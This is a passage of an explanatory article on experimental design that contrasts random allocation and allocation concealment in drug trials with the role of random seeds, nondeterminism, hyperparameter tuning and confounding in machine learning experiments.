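# Random seeds, run-to-run variance and the randomization question in machine learning experiments

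## What does random allocation do in a trial, and what does a random seed do in a training run?

Random allocation assigns experimental units to treatments by chance. An experimental unit is the smallest thing that can independently receive a treatment, which in a drug trial is usually a patient. Patients differ before treatment begins, and random allocation keeps those differences from influencing which treatment each patient gets. A random seed is a number that starts a pseudorandom generator, a program that produces a sequence of values that look random but follow entirely from the seed. Machine learning researchers set seeds when they train a model because training leaves many small decisions to chance.

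Reviewers of medical trials first check how the investigators randomized participants and whether anyone could have predicted the next assignment. A reader who checks for the same things in a machine learning experiment will usually find no allocation, but may well find a list of seeds. Whether seeds can substitute for random allocation depends on what each does.

### Random allocation in a small drug trial

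Suppose forty patients with pneumonia enter a trial comparing a new antibiotic with the standard one, with twenty patients in each arm (treatment condition). Of the forty, twenty have mild pneumonia and recover in 6 days, and twenty have severe pneumonia and recover in 12. Suppose also that the two drugs work equally well, so a sound trial should find no difference between them. Severity is a prognostic factor, which is a patient characteristic that is present before treatment and predicts the outcome.

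If the physicians choose who gets the new drug instead, they hesitate to try it on very ill people, so they give it to 15 of the mild cases and only 5 of the severe ones. Recovery then takes an average of 7.5 days with the new drug and 10.5 days in the other arm, so the drug seems to save three days even though it has no advantage. The estimated effect is distorted by confounding, because severity influences both the treatment patients receive and their outcome. A statistician could correct for this by comparing mild cases with mild cases and severe with severe, but only if somebody recorded severity. Random allocation needs no such record. *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019) explains that it prevents both known and unknown prognostic factors from influencing who gets which treatment, so that on average the groups have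 the same prognosis at the start.

Random allocation balances the groups only on average. If chance splits the forty patients into two groups of twenty, the new drug's group will not always contain ten mild cases. With *m* mild cases in that group, the drug appears to save 0.6*m* − 6 days, which is zero when *m* is 10 and three days when *m* is 15. This apparent saving can be positive or negative, and its standard deviation over all possible allocations is about one day. About one allocation in 520 gives the new drug 15 or more mild cases, a split at least as favourable to it as the physicians' own. In a trial of 4,000 patients with the same mix of cases, the standard deviation falls to a tenth of a day.

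Before the first patient enrolls, trialists generate the allocation sequence, a list that assigns each successive patient to an arm. They usually use a computer, but coin tosses, dice, shuffled cards and printed tables of random numbers also work. Many trials restrict the randomness a little. Blocked randomization keeps the arms close in size by giving each drug to, say, two of every four consecutive patients, and careful trialists vary the block size so that nobody can predict the last assignment in a block. Stratified randomization uses separate lists for groups such as mild and severe cases. Minimization assigns each new patient to the arm that best balances chosen prognostic factors, generally with some random element. Alternating between the drugs, or assigning them by odd and even birth dates, is not random. Alternation might still produce similar groups, but anyone who knows the rule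 can predict the next assignment.

Knowing the next assignment in advance can defeat the purpose of a random list. If the recruiting physician knows that the next place belongs to the new drug and the next patient is gravely ill, the physician can declare the patient unsuitable or postpone enrolment until the standard drug comes up, so that severity again affects who gets which drug. Allocation concealment prevents this by hiding the next assignment from those who enrol participants until enrolment is settled. Typically, the physician registers the patient with a central office by telephone or online, and only then learns the assignment. Trials can also use numbered drug containers of identical appearance, or sealed envelopes that can't be read even when held up to the light.

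*Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) notes that some review authors confuse allocation concealment with blinding. Concealment keeps the next assignment hidden until it is made, while blinding keeps patients, carers or the people who measure outcomes from learning afterwards which treatment a patient is receiving, so that the knowledge cannot change how they behave or what they record. A trial comparing surgery with tablets cannot blind its patients, who will notice the operation, but it can still conceal the allocation, because a central office can withhold the next assignment whatever the treatments are.

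### How reviewers judge the randomization

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, recommends the RoB 2 tool for judging the risk of bias in a result from a randomized trial. Risk of bias is the risk that a study's design or conduct pushes its result systematically in one direction. The tool covers five domains: randomization, deviations from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome and selective reporting. In each domain, the reviewer answers signalling questions, which are mostly factual, and an algorithm uses the answers to propose a judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

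The randomization domain has three signalling questions. Did the allocation sequence contain a random component? Did it stay concealed until participants had enrolled and received their assignments? Do differences between the groups at baseline (before treatment) suggest a problem with the randomization? The reviewer can answer yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. A "probably" answer rests more on judgement than on firm evidence. The algorithm treats it like the plain answer, so in the table "yes" includes "probably yes" and "no" includes "probably no".

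| Allocation concealed? | Sequence random? | Baseline differences suggest a problem? | Proposed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, or no information | No, or no information | Low risk |
| Yes | No | Any answer | Some concerns |
| Yes | Any answer | Yes | Some concerns |
| No information | Any answer | No, or no information | Some concerns |
| No information | Any answer | Yes | High risk |
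| No | Any answer | Any answer | High risk |

Concealment matters most. A trial without it is rated at high risk of bias whatever the other answers are, while a trial with good concealment but a non-random sequence raises only some concerns. That combination is rare, because a systematic rule such as alternation can hardly ever be hidden from the people who apply it. Reviewers may override the algorithm if they give reasons. One reason Higgins and colleagues offer, which is also relevant to machine learning, is that the importance of concealment may depend on how much potential participants differ in prognosis.

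Poor randomization moderately exaggerates treatment effects, on average. Higgins and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of seven studies that each compared large collections of trials by their methods. Trials with an inadequate or unclear method of generating the sequence exaggerated the treatment effect by 7% on average, and those with inadequate or unclear concealment by 10%. The exaggeration was greater for subjective outcomes, and there was little or no sign of it for deaths. These averages include trials that merely failed to describe their methods as well as trials that used bad ones, so they are a poor guide to how biased a single manipulated trial could be. Many trials don't describe their methods adequately. In journals that endorse the CONSORT reporting guideline, 45% of trials reported concealment adequately, compared with 22% in other journals. When a report doesn't describe how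 the sequence was generated, a reviewer need not always answer "no information" to the question of whether it was random. "Probably yes" can be reasonable for a large trial run by an experienced unit and published in a journal with a tight word limit.

Chance produces baseline differences in any randomized trial, and RoB 2 does not count them as bias. Higgins and colleagues give the example of a trial with 250 participants per group and five prognostic factors, each present in a fifth of the participants. The chance that at least one factor differs between the groups by more than 7 percentage points is 23%. Over many trials, the average effect of such imbalances on the result is zero, and the confidence interval around the estimated effect already allows for them. Trialists may still adjust for an imbalance, preferably by a rule they fixed in advance.

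A reviewer should be alarmed by differences too large to be plausibly due to chance, such as group sizes far from the planned ratio, far more than one in twenty baseline comparisons reaching significance at the 5% level, or a sharp imbalance in a key prognostic factor. Groups that are too similar are also suspicious, because random allocation leaves some imbalance, which fabricated data may lack.

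Reviewers use ROBINS-I, the corresponding tool for non-randomized studies of interventions, when no random allocation took place. *The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies* (Sterne, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) sets out its second version. Before assessing any study, reviewers list the important confounding factors, which for the antibiotic would include severity and probably age. For each study they then describe a target trial, the hypothetical randomized trial that the study imitates, which doesn't have to be ethical or feasible. Confounding is the first of six domains, and the others are the classification of treatments, the selection of participants, missing data, measurement and selective reporting. The grades are low, moderate, serious and critical risk, and a result at critical risk should generally be left out of any synthesis. Even the best grade for confounding carries a proviso,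 because an observational study cannot rule out confounding by a factor that nobody controlled for. Sterne and colleagues allow a very rare exception when the treatment received is known to be unrelated to any prognostic factor, or when no such factor exists.

### What a seed fixes in training

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, its weights, joined by fixed arithmetic. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each using a small batch of examples. The data, code, starting model and settings form the recipe, which is everything that specifies this procedure except its seeds. A run is one complete execution of the procedure and yields one model. When researchers compare training methods, the run is the experimental unit, as the patient is in the drug trial. The seed affects the run at several points.

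The seed first affects a training run through the initial weights, which the generator draws when a network is trained from scratch. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, needs fewer random values because the weights already exist. Researchers often save money, though, by freezing those weights and training a small addition called an adapter. In LoRA, a widely used design, the adapter adds a product of two thin matrices, *BA*, to a frozen weight matrix *W*. In the usual setup, the software fills *A* with random numbers and *B* with zeros. Their product is then zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did without the adapter, whatever the seed. The seed starts to matter at the first training step, because the random numbers in *A* determine which changes to the model an adjustment of *B* can produce.

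The seed also sets the order of the data. Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so the same examples in another order lead to a somewhat different model. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) documents this ordering for a language model whose training anyone can audit. One random number generator, started by the training seed alone, picks the source of the next document (web pages, code, mathematics and so on). A second, which combines the seed with the source's name and the number of completed passes through it, shuffles the files of that source. A third shuffles the documents within each file. Together, the seed and the list of data files determine the whole stream of text.

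Some training recipes add dropout, which sets a random fraction of the network's internal values to zero at each training step so that the model does not come to depend on a few of them. The random number generator determines which values are set to zero.

In reinforcement learning, the seed helps determine the training data as well as their order. The model produces its own attempts at a task through random draws, a process researchers call exploration. A scoring rule rewards some of these attempts, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. If an odd shortcut turns up early in one run and earns a reward, later attempts will contain more of it, and training will strengthen it again. In a run with another seed, the shortcut may turn up much later or never.

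After training, chance comes in once more when the model generates text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, take the process apart. The model reads the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. A formula turns the scores *z* into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *T* is the temperature, a setting that spreads the probabilities out when it is high and concentrates them when it is low. For example, after "the patient felt", the model might give "better" a probability of 0.6, "worse" 0.3 and "dizzy" 0.1. The generator then draws a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.6 selects "better", one from 0.6 to 0.9 selects "worse", and a higher one selects "dizzy". The chosen token is added to the text before the model calculates the next probabilities, so one different draw can change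 the rest of the answer. At temperature zero, the software takes the most probable token without drawing a number.

Hydari and Iqbal describe the same step in two ways. The output is a sample from a distribution until someone fixes the state of the generator. Once that state, the weights, the preceding text, the decoding method and the numerical environment are all fixed, the output is an ordinary function of its inputs. A seed does not control anything outside that list. For example, if the model is an agent that looks things up, a web page may change between attempts.

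A training seed controls the randomness in training, so changing it while keeping the recipe the same produces a different model. The random attempts made during reinforcement learning fall under the training seed because they help form the model. A sampling seed controls the randomness when a finished model generates answers, so changing it produces another answer from the same model. A researcher who draws a thousand answers from one model can estimate quite closely how often that model gives a harmful answer, but not how often a second model from the same recipe would. If a paper reports "five seeds" without specifying the kind, readers cannot tell whether the researchers trained five models or sampled one model five times.

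### Why the same seed can give a different model

Training runs with the same seed can still produce different results. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it returns 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1.

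Training involves enormous numbers of such sums, which graphics processors (GPUs) split among many cores working in parallel. In one common operation, the atomic add, each core adds its share to a running total as soon as it finishes. The order in which the cores finish can vary between executions, and the rounding varies with it. According to Thinking Machines, a language model needs no atomic adds to compute an answer, but one widely used routine for the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to change the weights, often uses them. Two runs with the same recipe, seed and machine can therefore differ in the last digit of some weight, and the difference can grow. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single bit of the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model.

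The same seed may not reproduce a run on a different machine. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, where a computation repeats exactly on one machine in one environment, from reproducibility, where it gives the same bits on different hardware. They point out that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU will produce three different random sequences from one seed because each platform has its own generator. PyTorch, a standard software library for training, has a deterministic mode, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that the mode's guarantee covers only one release on one platform.

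Training can be made exactly repeatable. Donaghy and colleagues forced every sum into a fixed order and replaced the random number generators with one that computes each value directly from the seed and a position. They trained a model whose individual steps anyone can replay bit for bit on ordinary hardware. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, DeepSeek-V4, a far larger model, also had a training system that was deterministic from end to end. Exact repeatability usually makes training somewhat slower, and in a run whose developers did not ensure it, the seed records what the researchers set but does not guarantee that another run will produce the same model.

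Finished models show a related effect, but the main cause is different. Thinking Machines asked one large model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero, which involves no random draw, and got 80 different answers. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They differed because the server processed requests in batches of varying size, and the batch size changed the order in which the model's calculations added numbers. After the engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical.

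### One generator, two purposes

A trial's allocation list can also come from a seeded generator. The statistician enters a seed and the program prints the list. An auditor can later enter the same seed to reproduce the list and check the trial's assignments against it. A pseudorandom list is adequate because the assignments only have to be unrelated to the patients' prognosis and unpredictable to the people who recruit them. A good generator achieves both as long as the recruiters don't have the seed, since they could use it with the program to print every future assignment. The trial's seed must therefore stay secret during enrolment, whereas a machine learning researcher can publish a seed in the code before the run begins without harm.

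Secrecy differs between trials and training runs because the random generator does a different job in each. In a trial, its output determines which arm each patient joins. In a training run, the researcher has normally chosen the arm before the generator starts, by writing the new method or the baseline into the configuration file. The generator then determines the starting weights, the order of the examples and the other matters described above within that arm.

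### Bias and imprecision

*RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) defines bias as a systematic deviation from the effect that a large, flawless randomized trial would show. The trial has to be large because even a flawless small one can miss the true effect by chance. This uncertainty from chance is called imprecision, and it shrinks as independent observations accumulate.

A person who weighs exactly 70 kg uses two bathroom scales. The first always reads 2 kg high, so the average of a hundred readings is still 72 kg. The second is right on average, but its readings scatter with a standard deviation of 2 kg. Averaging four of its readings reduces the standard deviation to 1 kg, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.2 kg. In general, if a scale has a constant error *b* and a scatter *s*, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the average of *n* readings is √(*b*² + *s*²/*n*). With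 a single reading, this error is 2 kg for either scale, and nobody could tell from that reading which kind of scale produced it. Repeated readings reveal the second scale's scatter, but they make the first scale look accurate because its readings all agree.

The antibiotic trial contains both errors. When physicians chose who received the worthless drug, it appeared to have a three-day advantage. If they had assigned 4,000 patients in the same way, the apparent advantage would still have been three days, with a much narrower confidence interval around the wrong answer. With random allocation, the estimate varied by chance, by about one day with forty patients and a tenth of a day with 4,000.

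A constant error biases a comparison only if it affects the arms unequally. A scale that reads 2 kg too high for everyone doesn't change the difference in average weight between two groups of patients. But if only one group's clinic uses that scale, the difference is off by 2 kg, and weighing more patients will not correct it.

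## Does varying the seed do the work of random allocation?

Varying the seed does part of what random allocation does. Researchers who train several models with different seeds learn how much their results vary by chance, and can use this in a significance test. But varying the seed doesn't protect against other differences between the arms, such as more careful tuning of the new method. Potential outcomes, a notation statisticians use for causal effects, show why.

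### Potential outcomes of patients and seeds

A patient in a two-arm trial has two potential outcomes: *Y*(1), the result with the new treatment, and *Y*(0), the result with the control. The effect on that patient is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Nobody can observe it, because the patient receives only one of the treatments, so a trial compares the average outcomes of different patients. Let *T* = 1 for patients who receive the new treatment and *T* = 0 for the others. The comparison then has two parts:

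E[*Y*(1) | *T* = 1] − E[*Y*(0) | *T* = 0] = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *T* = 1] + (E[*Y*(0) | *T* = 1] − E[*Y*(0) | *T* = 0])

Here E means "the average of" and the vertical bar means "among". The first term on the right is the effect on the treated patients. The term in parentheses is the difference the two groups would have shown if everybody had received the control. When physicians chose who got the new antibiotic, the drugs worked equally well, so the first term was zero, and the term in parentheses was 7.5 − 10.5 = −3 days. Random allocation makes the term in parentheses zero on average.

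In a training experiment, a seed takes the patient's place. Let *Y*ₛ(1) be the score of the model that the new method produces with seed *s*, and *Y*ₛ(0) the score of the baseline model with the same seed. The effect is the average of *Y*ₛ(1) − *Y*ₛ(0) over all seeds. Researchers can run each seed both ways, so they can fill in a table that would be half empty in a trial:

| Seed | Baseline, *Y*ₛ(0) | New method, *Y*ₛ(1) | Difference |
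|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 72 | +2 |
| 2 | 66 | 69 | +3 |
| 3 | 71 | 70 | −1 |
| 4 | 69 | 73 | +4 |
| Average | 69 | 71 | +2 |

Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe the same advantage in simulated epidemics. Suppose a simulated person catches a disease if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below the risk of infection, which is 0.5 without a vaccine and 0.3 with it. If the number is 0.4, the person falls ill without the vaccine and stays well with it. The modeller can see both outcomes and conclude that the vaccine prevented this infection, which nobody could establish about a real patient.

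That conclusion holds only if the same event receives the same random number in both simulations, and reusing the seed does not guarantee this. Most programs take the next number in the seed's sequence whenever they need one. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a placebo vaccine. It protects nobody, but the program draws one extra number for each vaccinated person to check for protection, so every later event receives a different number than it would have without the vaccine. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the equivalent in training. Two networks of different sizes need different numbers of random starting values, so a single global seed leaves the generator in a different state for each network. If that happened in the table above, the −1 for seed 3 would be the difference between two unrelated runs. The averages would still be valid, because each column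 would contain a fair sample of what its recipe produces. If the random numbers do match across the arms, they can make the comparison more precise without changing the effect it estimates.

Experiments that vary the seed also avoid the problem that random allocation solves. If both arms use the same seeds, the term in parentheses is exactly zero. If they use different seeds, it is zero on average, as long as nobody selected the seeds by their results. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, begin with identical models, so none starts at a disadvantage the way a patient with severe pneumonia does. Some seeds give better results than others, but nobody knows which ones before training, so this cannot influence which arm a seed is assigned to.

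### Twenty settings against one

The 1 and 0 in this notation stand for whole recipes, and two recipes can differ in more than the method under test. They often differ in their hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers choose before training. An example is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. Let *Y*ₛ(*a*, *h*) be the score with seed *s*, method *a* and hyperparameters *h*. If the new method uses *h*₁ and the baseline uses *h*₀, the difference for each seed is:

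*Y*ₛ(1, *h*₁) − *Y*ₛ(0, *h*₀) = [*Y*ₛ(1, *h*₁) − *Y*ₛ(0, *h*₁)] + [*Y*ₛ(0, *h*₁) − *Y*ₛ(0, *h*₀)]

The first bracket is the method's effect at the new hyperparameters. The second is how much the baseline would gain by switching to those hyperparameters. Averaging over more seeds estimates the sum more precisely, but it does not shrink the second bracket.

Suppose a new method has no effect, but its developers try 20 hyperparameter settings and keep the best, while they run the baseline with only one. Suppose also that the true quality of a setting, meaning its average score over all seeds, follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the new method appears to gain about 3.7 points. It will have the better setting in 20 out of 21 such studies on average, because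 it loses only when the baseline's setting is the best of all 21. These figures assume that the developers can identify the best setting. If they judge each setting by a single run, and runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 1 point, they will sometimes pick the wrong one, and the average gain falls to about 3.3 points.

Running more seeds makes the wrong conclusion look better supported. If the true gap between the two recipes is 3.7 points, the 95% confidence interval would typically extend from about 2.5 to 4.9 points with five runs in each arm, and from about 3.4 to 4.0 with a hundred. From the hundred runs, the developers correctly conclude that one recipe scores higher, but they then credit the wrong part of it.

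This is a form of confounding. The developers of the new recipe determine both the method and the quality of the tuning, so their decision is a common cause of the treatment and the score. Dividing the seeds between the arms at random would not help, because the better settings would still go to whichever seeds received the new method. A drug trial would have the same weakness if patients on the new drug also got better nursing. RoB 2 covers this outside its randomization domain. Higgins and colleagues explain that reviewers interested in the effect of adhering to a treatment may ask whether important treatments outside the protocol were balanced between the groups. In the training experiment, the developers could balance the tuning by trying 20 settings for the baseline too, which would reduce the expected gain to zero.

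### Gains that depended on the baseline's settings

Weak baselines are a practical concern in the study of optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights. Developers of several new optimizers have reported training language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that adjusting one hyperparameter, the learning rate, in a widely used AdamW recipe taken from GPT-3 can double training speed. A new optimizer tested against the unadjusted recipe could therefore seem twice as fast as AdamW even if it is no better.

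Giving both arms the same settings does not always solve the problem. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) examined the claim that language models learn better if they train on synthetic patterns before any text. The team first reproduced an earlier experiment, in which a model with 400 million parameters trained on patterns from simulated grids and then on about 9 billion tokens of text. The synthetic patterns improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 5.4%. The team then reduced the standard deviation of the random starting values in the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) from 1 to 0.02. This improved the baseline by 9.0%, and the advantage of the synthetic patterns disappeared.

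Both arms of the original experiment used the larger scale, so the second bracket in the equation was zero. But the first bracket measured the method's effect at a scale that made the baseline perform worse. More seeds would not have revealed this, because a seed determines which starting values the software draws and doesn't change the scale of their distribution. Stern and colleagues did find that synthetic patterns helped models with only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, even after tuning the starting values for every method, but this benefit had disappeared by a billion tokens.

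Stokes, Shrier and Steele (2023), in *Simulation Experiments as a Causal Problem*, found confounding in a textbook experiment that they repeated 5,000 times. The experiment tests whether a small neural network learns one type of function better than another. The first function has 2 inputs, and the second, a product of small numbers, has 10. To make the comparison fair, its designers scaled the noise in the data so that the signal was four times as strong for both functions, and they divided the network's error by the noise variance. But a product of ten small numbers is tiny, so its noise had to be tiny too, with a standard deviation of about 0.0000029, compared with 0.29 for the first function. Dividing by such a small variance greatly inflates the error.

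The second function looked worse by many orders of magnitude across the 5,000 repetitions, each with newly drawn data. Stokes and colleagues could not attribute this to the type of function, because the number of inputs and the amount of noise had also changed. They suspect the textbook's figure of 10 inputs is a misprint, since 2 inputs gave results much closer to the published ones. Even so, their reconstruction shows that a comparison can be as confounded after thousands of random repetitions as after one.

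### What random seeds do justify

According to *The origin of randomization*, scholars widely credit the statistician R. A. Fisher as the first systematic advocate of randomization. Cox (2009), in *Randomization in the Design of Experiments*, distinguishes three purposes: avoiding bias, providing a secure basis for estimating error, and allowing exact tests of significance. Zhao (2022), summarizing Cox's argument in *Fisher, Statistics, and Randomization*, adds that the experimenter should avoid bias in a publicly convincing way. A sceptic who distrusts the physicians in the antibiotic trial can still trust a concealed random list. A list of seeds does not reassure the sceptic in this way about the tuning, which they would have to inspect separately.

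Seeds serve the other two purposes well. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks interpreting small differences between ways of fine-tuning a model to reason in Greek. They then retrained one configuration, changing only the seed, and its benchmark score moved by 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. Without the repeated runs, they could not have judged whether those effects exceeded chance variation.

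Drawing seeds at random also justifies a significance test, even without random allocation. The scores in each arm are then a random sample of the scores that its recipe can produce, and an ordinary two-sample test needs little more than that. In medical trials, investigators allocate patients at random, but the patients are usually volunteers from a few hospitals and not a random sample of everybody with the disease. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the drug caused the difference among the enrolled patients, but readers need further arguments to extend the result to other patients. The result of a seed experiment extends easily to other seeds, but readers need further arguments to establish what caused the difference between the arms.

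Researchers can allocate seeds at random too, and then use a randomization test that goes back to Fisher. Bailey (2012) retells his best-known illustration in *Randomization 50 years after Fisher*. A lady declared that she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher proposed giving her eight cups in random order, four of each kind. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so a guesser has one chance in 70 of getting them all right.

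Suppose a researcher takes eight seeds, assigns four at random to a new method and gives the rest to the baseline. The new method scores 71, 73, 74 and 76, and the baseline scores 68, 69, 70 and 72, a difference in averages of 3.75 points. If the choice of method made no difference to any run, each seed would have had the same score in the other arm. The researcher can therefore work out the difference for all 70 ways of dividing these eight scores. Only two of them put the new method ahead by 3.75 points or more, which gives a one-sided *p*-value of 2/70, or about 0.03. The calculation does not assume that the scores follow any particular distribution. With three seeds in each arm there are only 20 divisions, so the *p*-value cannot be lower than 0.05. Cox likewise sees only a limited role for randomization in very small experiments.

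The test is valid, but its null hypothesis is about whole recipes, so a *p*-value of 0.03 is evidence that the two recipes perform differently. The researcher would get the same scores and *p*-value if the 3.75 points came from trying 20 hyperparameter settings for one arm and only one for the other.

### Randomizing more than the training seed

The case for randomization is stronger when researchers randomize more of the procedure. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend randomizing as many sources of variation as possible, including the division of the data into training and test sets and the whole hyperparameter search. They studied five tasks, ranging from image classification to predicting whether protein fragments bind to an immune molecule, and varied each source of chance in training 200 times while holding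 the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance in scores. Varying the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much as varying the initial weights.

An experiment that varies only the initial weights thus supports a claim about one sample of data and the outcome of one search. If the researchers also vary the data and the search, they can claim that the method does better on data of this kind when somebody tunes it in this way. Bouthillier and colleagues give a formula for what happens when *k* runs share the result of a single search. If each run has variance *V* and any two of them have correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average is:

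*V*/*k* + *ρV*(*k* − 1)/*k*

More runs shrink the first term towards zero, but the second grows towards *ρV*. The runs are correlated because they share the same good or bad luck in the search.

The earlier example has this problem even after the developers try 20 settings for each arm, because one search will still find a better setting than the other. The gap between the two winners is zero on average, but its standard deviation is about 1.5 points. With a hundred seeds in each arm, the confidence interval would extend only about 0.3 points on either side of the estimate, because it accounts for chance variation between training runs but not between searches.

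Bouthillier and colleagues found that, even on the task where varying only the initial weights worked best, any number of such runs estimated performance only about as well as two runs with separate hyperparameter searches. Varying everything except the search did as well as 2 to 100 runs with separate searches, depending on the task. A hundred runs took 21 hours with one shared search, compared with 1,070 hours with a new search for each run.

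This kind of randomization includes the tuning, which varying the training seed alone does not, but it removes the bias only if both arms get equal searches. A team that repeats the whole study a hundred times, each time trying 20 settings for the new method and one for the baseline, will still find a gain of 3.7 points.

### Computer experiments

Statisticians faced a similar question when engineers began to replace physical tests with simulations. Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, point out that many simulation programs are deterministic, so rerunning one with the same inputs gives the same output. Notz (2006), in *What Are Computer Experiments and How Do We Design Them?*, concludes that such experiments need no repetition, because they have no random error. They also need no randomization. In a field trial, randomization protects against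 influences that nobody has listed, such as a wet corner of the field, but the experimenter knows every input to a deterministic program.

Some simulations are themselves random, as neural network training is. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) observes that repeating runs then becomes useful again, but that there are still no outside influences and randomization is usually still unnecessary. Koehler and Owen (1996), in *Computer Experiments*, describe a way to introduce chance through the inputs, by selecting their values partly at random so that statisticians can calculate the uncertainty of their estimates. A machine learning team could do something similar by drawing 20 hyperparameter settings at random and training both methods with each one. This would estimate the average difference between the methods over a range of settings, and would show when a gain appears only at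 a setting where the baseline does badly.

This literature supports the usual practice of repeating training runs without random allocation, if the researchers know and control every input. They are better placed to do so than medical investigators, who cannot compare two groups of patients line by line as one can compare two configuration files. But knowing the inputs does not make the comparison fair. In the textbook experiment, the number of inputs and the amount of noise were known exactly, and the result was still confounded. Training also depends on conditions that the configuration file may omit, such as the hardware and software library versions.

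### What is still worth randomizing

Random allocation can help a training experiment when conditions outside the configuration file affect the results. Suppose a team has 16 runs, eight for each method, and two computing clusters that can take eight runs each. The newer cluster has a different version of a software library, which raises scores by 1 point. If the team runs the new method on the newer cluster and the baseline on the older one, the comparison will favor the new method by 1 point, and running more seeds with the same assignment will not remove this bias. Assigning the runs to clusters at random replaces the bias with a chance error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point. If the team suspects beforehand that the clusters differ, it can remove this error by placing exactly four runs of each method on each cluster, and then assign runs to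 individual machines at random.

*Randomization in Experimental Design* (1982), a Stanford dissertation, argues that several allocations may look equally informative on paper but have underlying differences, and that choosing at random prevents those differences from influencing which one the experimenter uses. This argument applies here because a team that writes a schedule by hand could bias the result even if it has an innocent reason for putting the new method on the newest machines, such as the method's need for more memory.

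Time can have the same effect as hardware. *Must We Randomize Our Experiment?* (Box, 1990) discusses the question for industrial experiments, including those on unstable systems, which some machine learning evaluations also involve. If a commercial model grades the answers, its provider may update it after the team evaluates the baseline but before the team evaluates the new method. Human graders may become stricter as they gain experience. The team can guard against both problems by submitting the answers from both arms together in random order. An experiment that assigns people to use one of two models needs random allocation in the full medical sense, because the people differ beforehand, just as patients do.

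### Comparing released models

Researchers often compare finished models from different developers, for example to learn whether a certain training method makes models safer. Each developer chose its method together with the training data, the size of the model and much else that may affect safety. Because the researchers did not assign the method, the comparison is an observational study, however carefully they test the models.

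Suppose that large models give harmful answers to 2% of test questions and small models to 6%, and that the training method makes no difference. Four developers use the method, and three of them release large models. Four others do not use it, and only one of them releases a large model. The average rate of harmful answers is then 3% with the method and 5% without it. Researchers can draw 10,000 answers from each model with different sampling seeds, which will make both averages very precise but will not remove the difference caused by model size. They cannot vary the training seed, because they have no access to the training. Adjusting for size would remove the difference, but only if the developers disclose the sizes.

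ROBINS-I fits better here than the randomization questions in RoB 2. Besides size, the reviewer might list as confounding factors the amount and date of the training data, other safety training, hidden instructions that the developer adds to each conversation, and filters that block some answers. In the target trial, one team would start from a single checkpoint and train several models with the method and several without it, keeping everything else the same. Comparing one developer's checkpoints from before and after a single stage of training comes fairly close to this trial, while comparing flagship models from two companies is very far from it.

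Confounding of this sort has affected claims that language models can replace networks designed for particular kinds of data, such as graphs, tables and proteins. Rezaee (2026) reviewed 186 papers on this question in *The Illusion of Replacement*. Where researchers had tested the claim directly, Rezaee traced apparently equal performance to differences in the information available to the systems, to test questions that had leaked into the training data, or to calculations that another program had performed.

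Outsiders can sometimes find the cause by altering a system themselves. Rezaee cites an experiment in which Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems. The much smaller systems that remained forecast as well as the originals or better. Comparing the original systems with other developers' systems could not have isolated the language model's contribution.

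## Why is there no allocation to conceal when every copy of the model is identical?

Allocation concealment stops recruiters from steering particular patients towards particular treatments. A researcher who fine-tunes copies of one checkpoint cannot bias the comparison this way, because the copies are identical until training starts. The researcher can still manipulate the results by choosing which runs to report after seeing the scores, but hiding the assignments would not prevent that.

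### How recruiters defeat a random list

A recruiter can bias a randomized trial only if the patients differ in prognosis and the recruiter can see the difference to some extent. The patients must also arrive one at a time, so that the recruiter can admit, postpone or refuse each of them. The recruiter must also be able to guess fairly well which treatment comes next.

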